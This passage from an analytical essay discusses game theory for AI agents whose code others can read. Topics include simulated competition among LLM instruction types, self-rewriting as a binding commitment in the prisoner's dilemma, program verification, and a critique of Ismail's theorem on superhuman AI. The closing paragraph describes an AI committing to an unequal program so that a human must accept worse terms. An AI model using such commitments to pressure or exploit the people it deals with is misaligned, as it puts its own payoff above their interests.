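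The researchers then used the average scores to simulate competition between the three types. In a coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their points took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these results as approximate program equilibria, but that seems too strong, because in a program equilibrium no other program would do better, and the simulation compared only three sets of instructions. The models' training data probably also included a great deal about tit for tat. In an earlier experiment that they cite, transparent agents trained by trial and reward did not converge to cooperation.

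### Self-modification as commitment

In that experiment, an agent could replace its program after every round, so each program was a promise for only one round. An agent that could visibly and permanently rewrite itself could make a longer-lasting promise, or a threat.

Suppose agent B moves first in the prisoner's dilemma, and agent A sees B's move before replying. Without a commitment, A will defect whatever B does, so B defects too. Now suppose A can rewrite its program before the game but cannot change it afterwards, and B sees the rewritten program before moving.

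| A's program | B's best move | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| Copy B's move | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| If B cooperates, cooperate half the time; otherwise defect | Cooperate | 4 | 1.5 |

By copying B's move, A makes a binding promise that benefits both agents. A gets 2 more points because it gives up the option of defecting against a cooperator, even though it would later have wanted to use that option. Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modification leaves out gains like this.

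If A promises to cooperate unconditionally, B can exploit A by defecting without risk. The last program lets A exploit B, because B gets only 1.5 points on average by cooperating but even less by defecting. B could protect itself by visibly rewriting its own program first, so that it cooperates only if A's program always cooperates in return. A would then do best to copy B's move. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first. If both commit to unequal terms at the same time, they may both end up defecting.

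All this depends on whether B can verify A's program. Let $v$ be the probability that A will run the program it has shown, and suppose that otherwise A will defect. If the program copies B's move, B expects $3v$ points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so B should cooperate if $v$ is above 1/3. With the unequal program, B expects only $1.5v$ from cooperating, so B should cooperate only if $v$ is above 2/3. An agent therefore needs to be more convincing to impose unequal terms than to offer fair ones.

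B has to check that the code it has read is the code that will run, and that A cannot change it back after B has moved. An agent that can still rewrite itself is no more bound than one that merely promises, so to commit itself it must give up that ability at least until the deal is complete. A large neural network would be hard to check, even for someone who could read every weight. It may be easier for the agent to hand the decision to a short, separate program, much as two people who distrust each other can leave a payment with a third party.

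### Whether readable code rules out superhuman AI

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, argues that an AI cannot be superhuman if people can read its code. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- *Access.* A person can read and copy the AI's strategy at any point in any game.
- *Rationality.* The person always chooses the best response to that strategy.
- *Freedom of the mind.* The AI cannot copy the person's brain or predict their choices from it.

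Ismail counts an AI as superhuman only if it outperforms the human player in at least one game and never does worse in any game. Experts must also never judge its strategy to be below average for human players.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. The total payoff grows each time someone continues, but a player gains by stopping just before the other does. If both players reason perfectly, and each knows that the other does, the first player stops at once. In experiments, people usually continue for a while and earn much more. An AI that nearly always stopped at once would therefore earn less than the average person. If it continues often enough to avoid this, a person who has read its strategy can choose the best moment to stop. Ismail argues that this person will get more than the AI, so the AI is not superhuman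 in either case.

Ismail accepts that the conclusion does not follow if any assumption fails. The rationality assumption is the least realistic, because it requires a person to calculate the best response to any strategy in any game. Someone with the full code of a strong chess program would still need enormous computing power to find a way to beat it.

The definition of "superhuman" is also very demanding. An AI that surpassed everyone at science, business and every other game would not qualify if a person who knew its strategy could beat it at the centipede game. By that standard, a brilliant negotiator would not count as skilled if an opponent could beat them by reading their mind. The proof also requires the AI to use the same strategy in a given game against ordinary people and against someone who has read its code. A more flexible AI could continue with ordinary players and stop at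 once against the person who knows its code.

Ismail recommends making AI research widely accessible and banning AI from copying human brains. The theorem does show that knowing an opponent's strategy while remaining unpredictable is a real advantage. But access can also help the AI. Suppose the AI is agent A in the commitment game and a person is agent B. All three assumptions can hold, yet if the AI commits to the unequal program, the person's best response is to cooperate and accept 1.5 points while the AI gets 4. The AI could not use the program to pressure the person if they could not read it.
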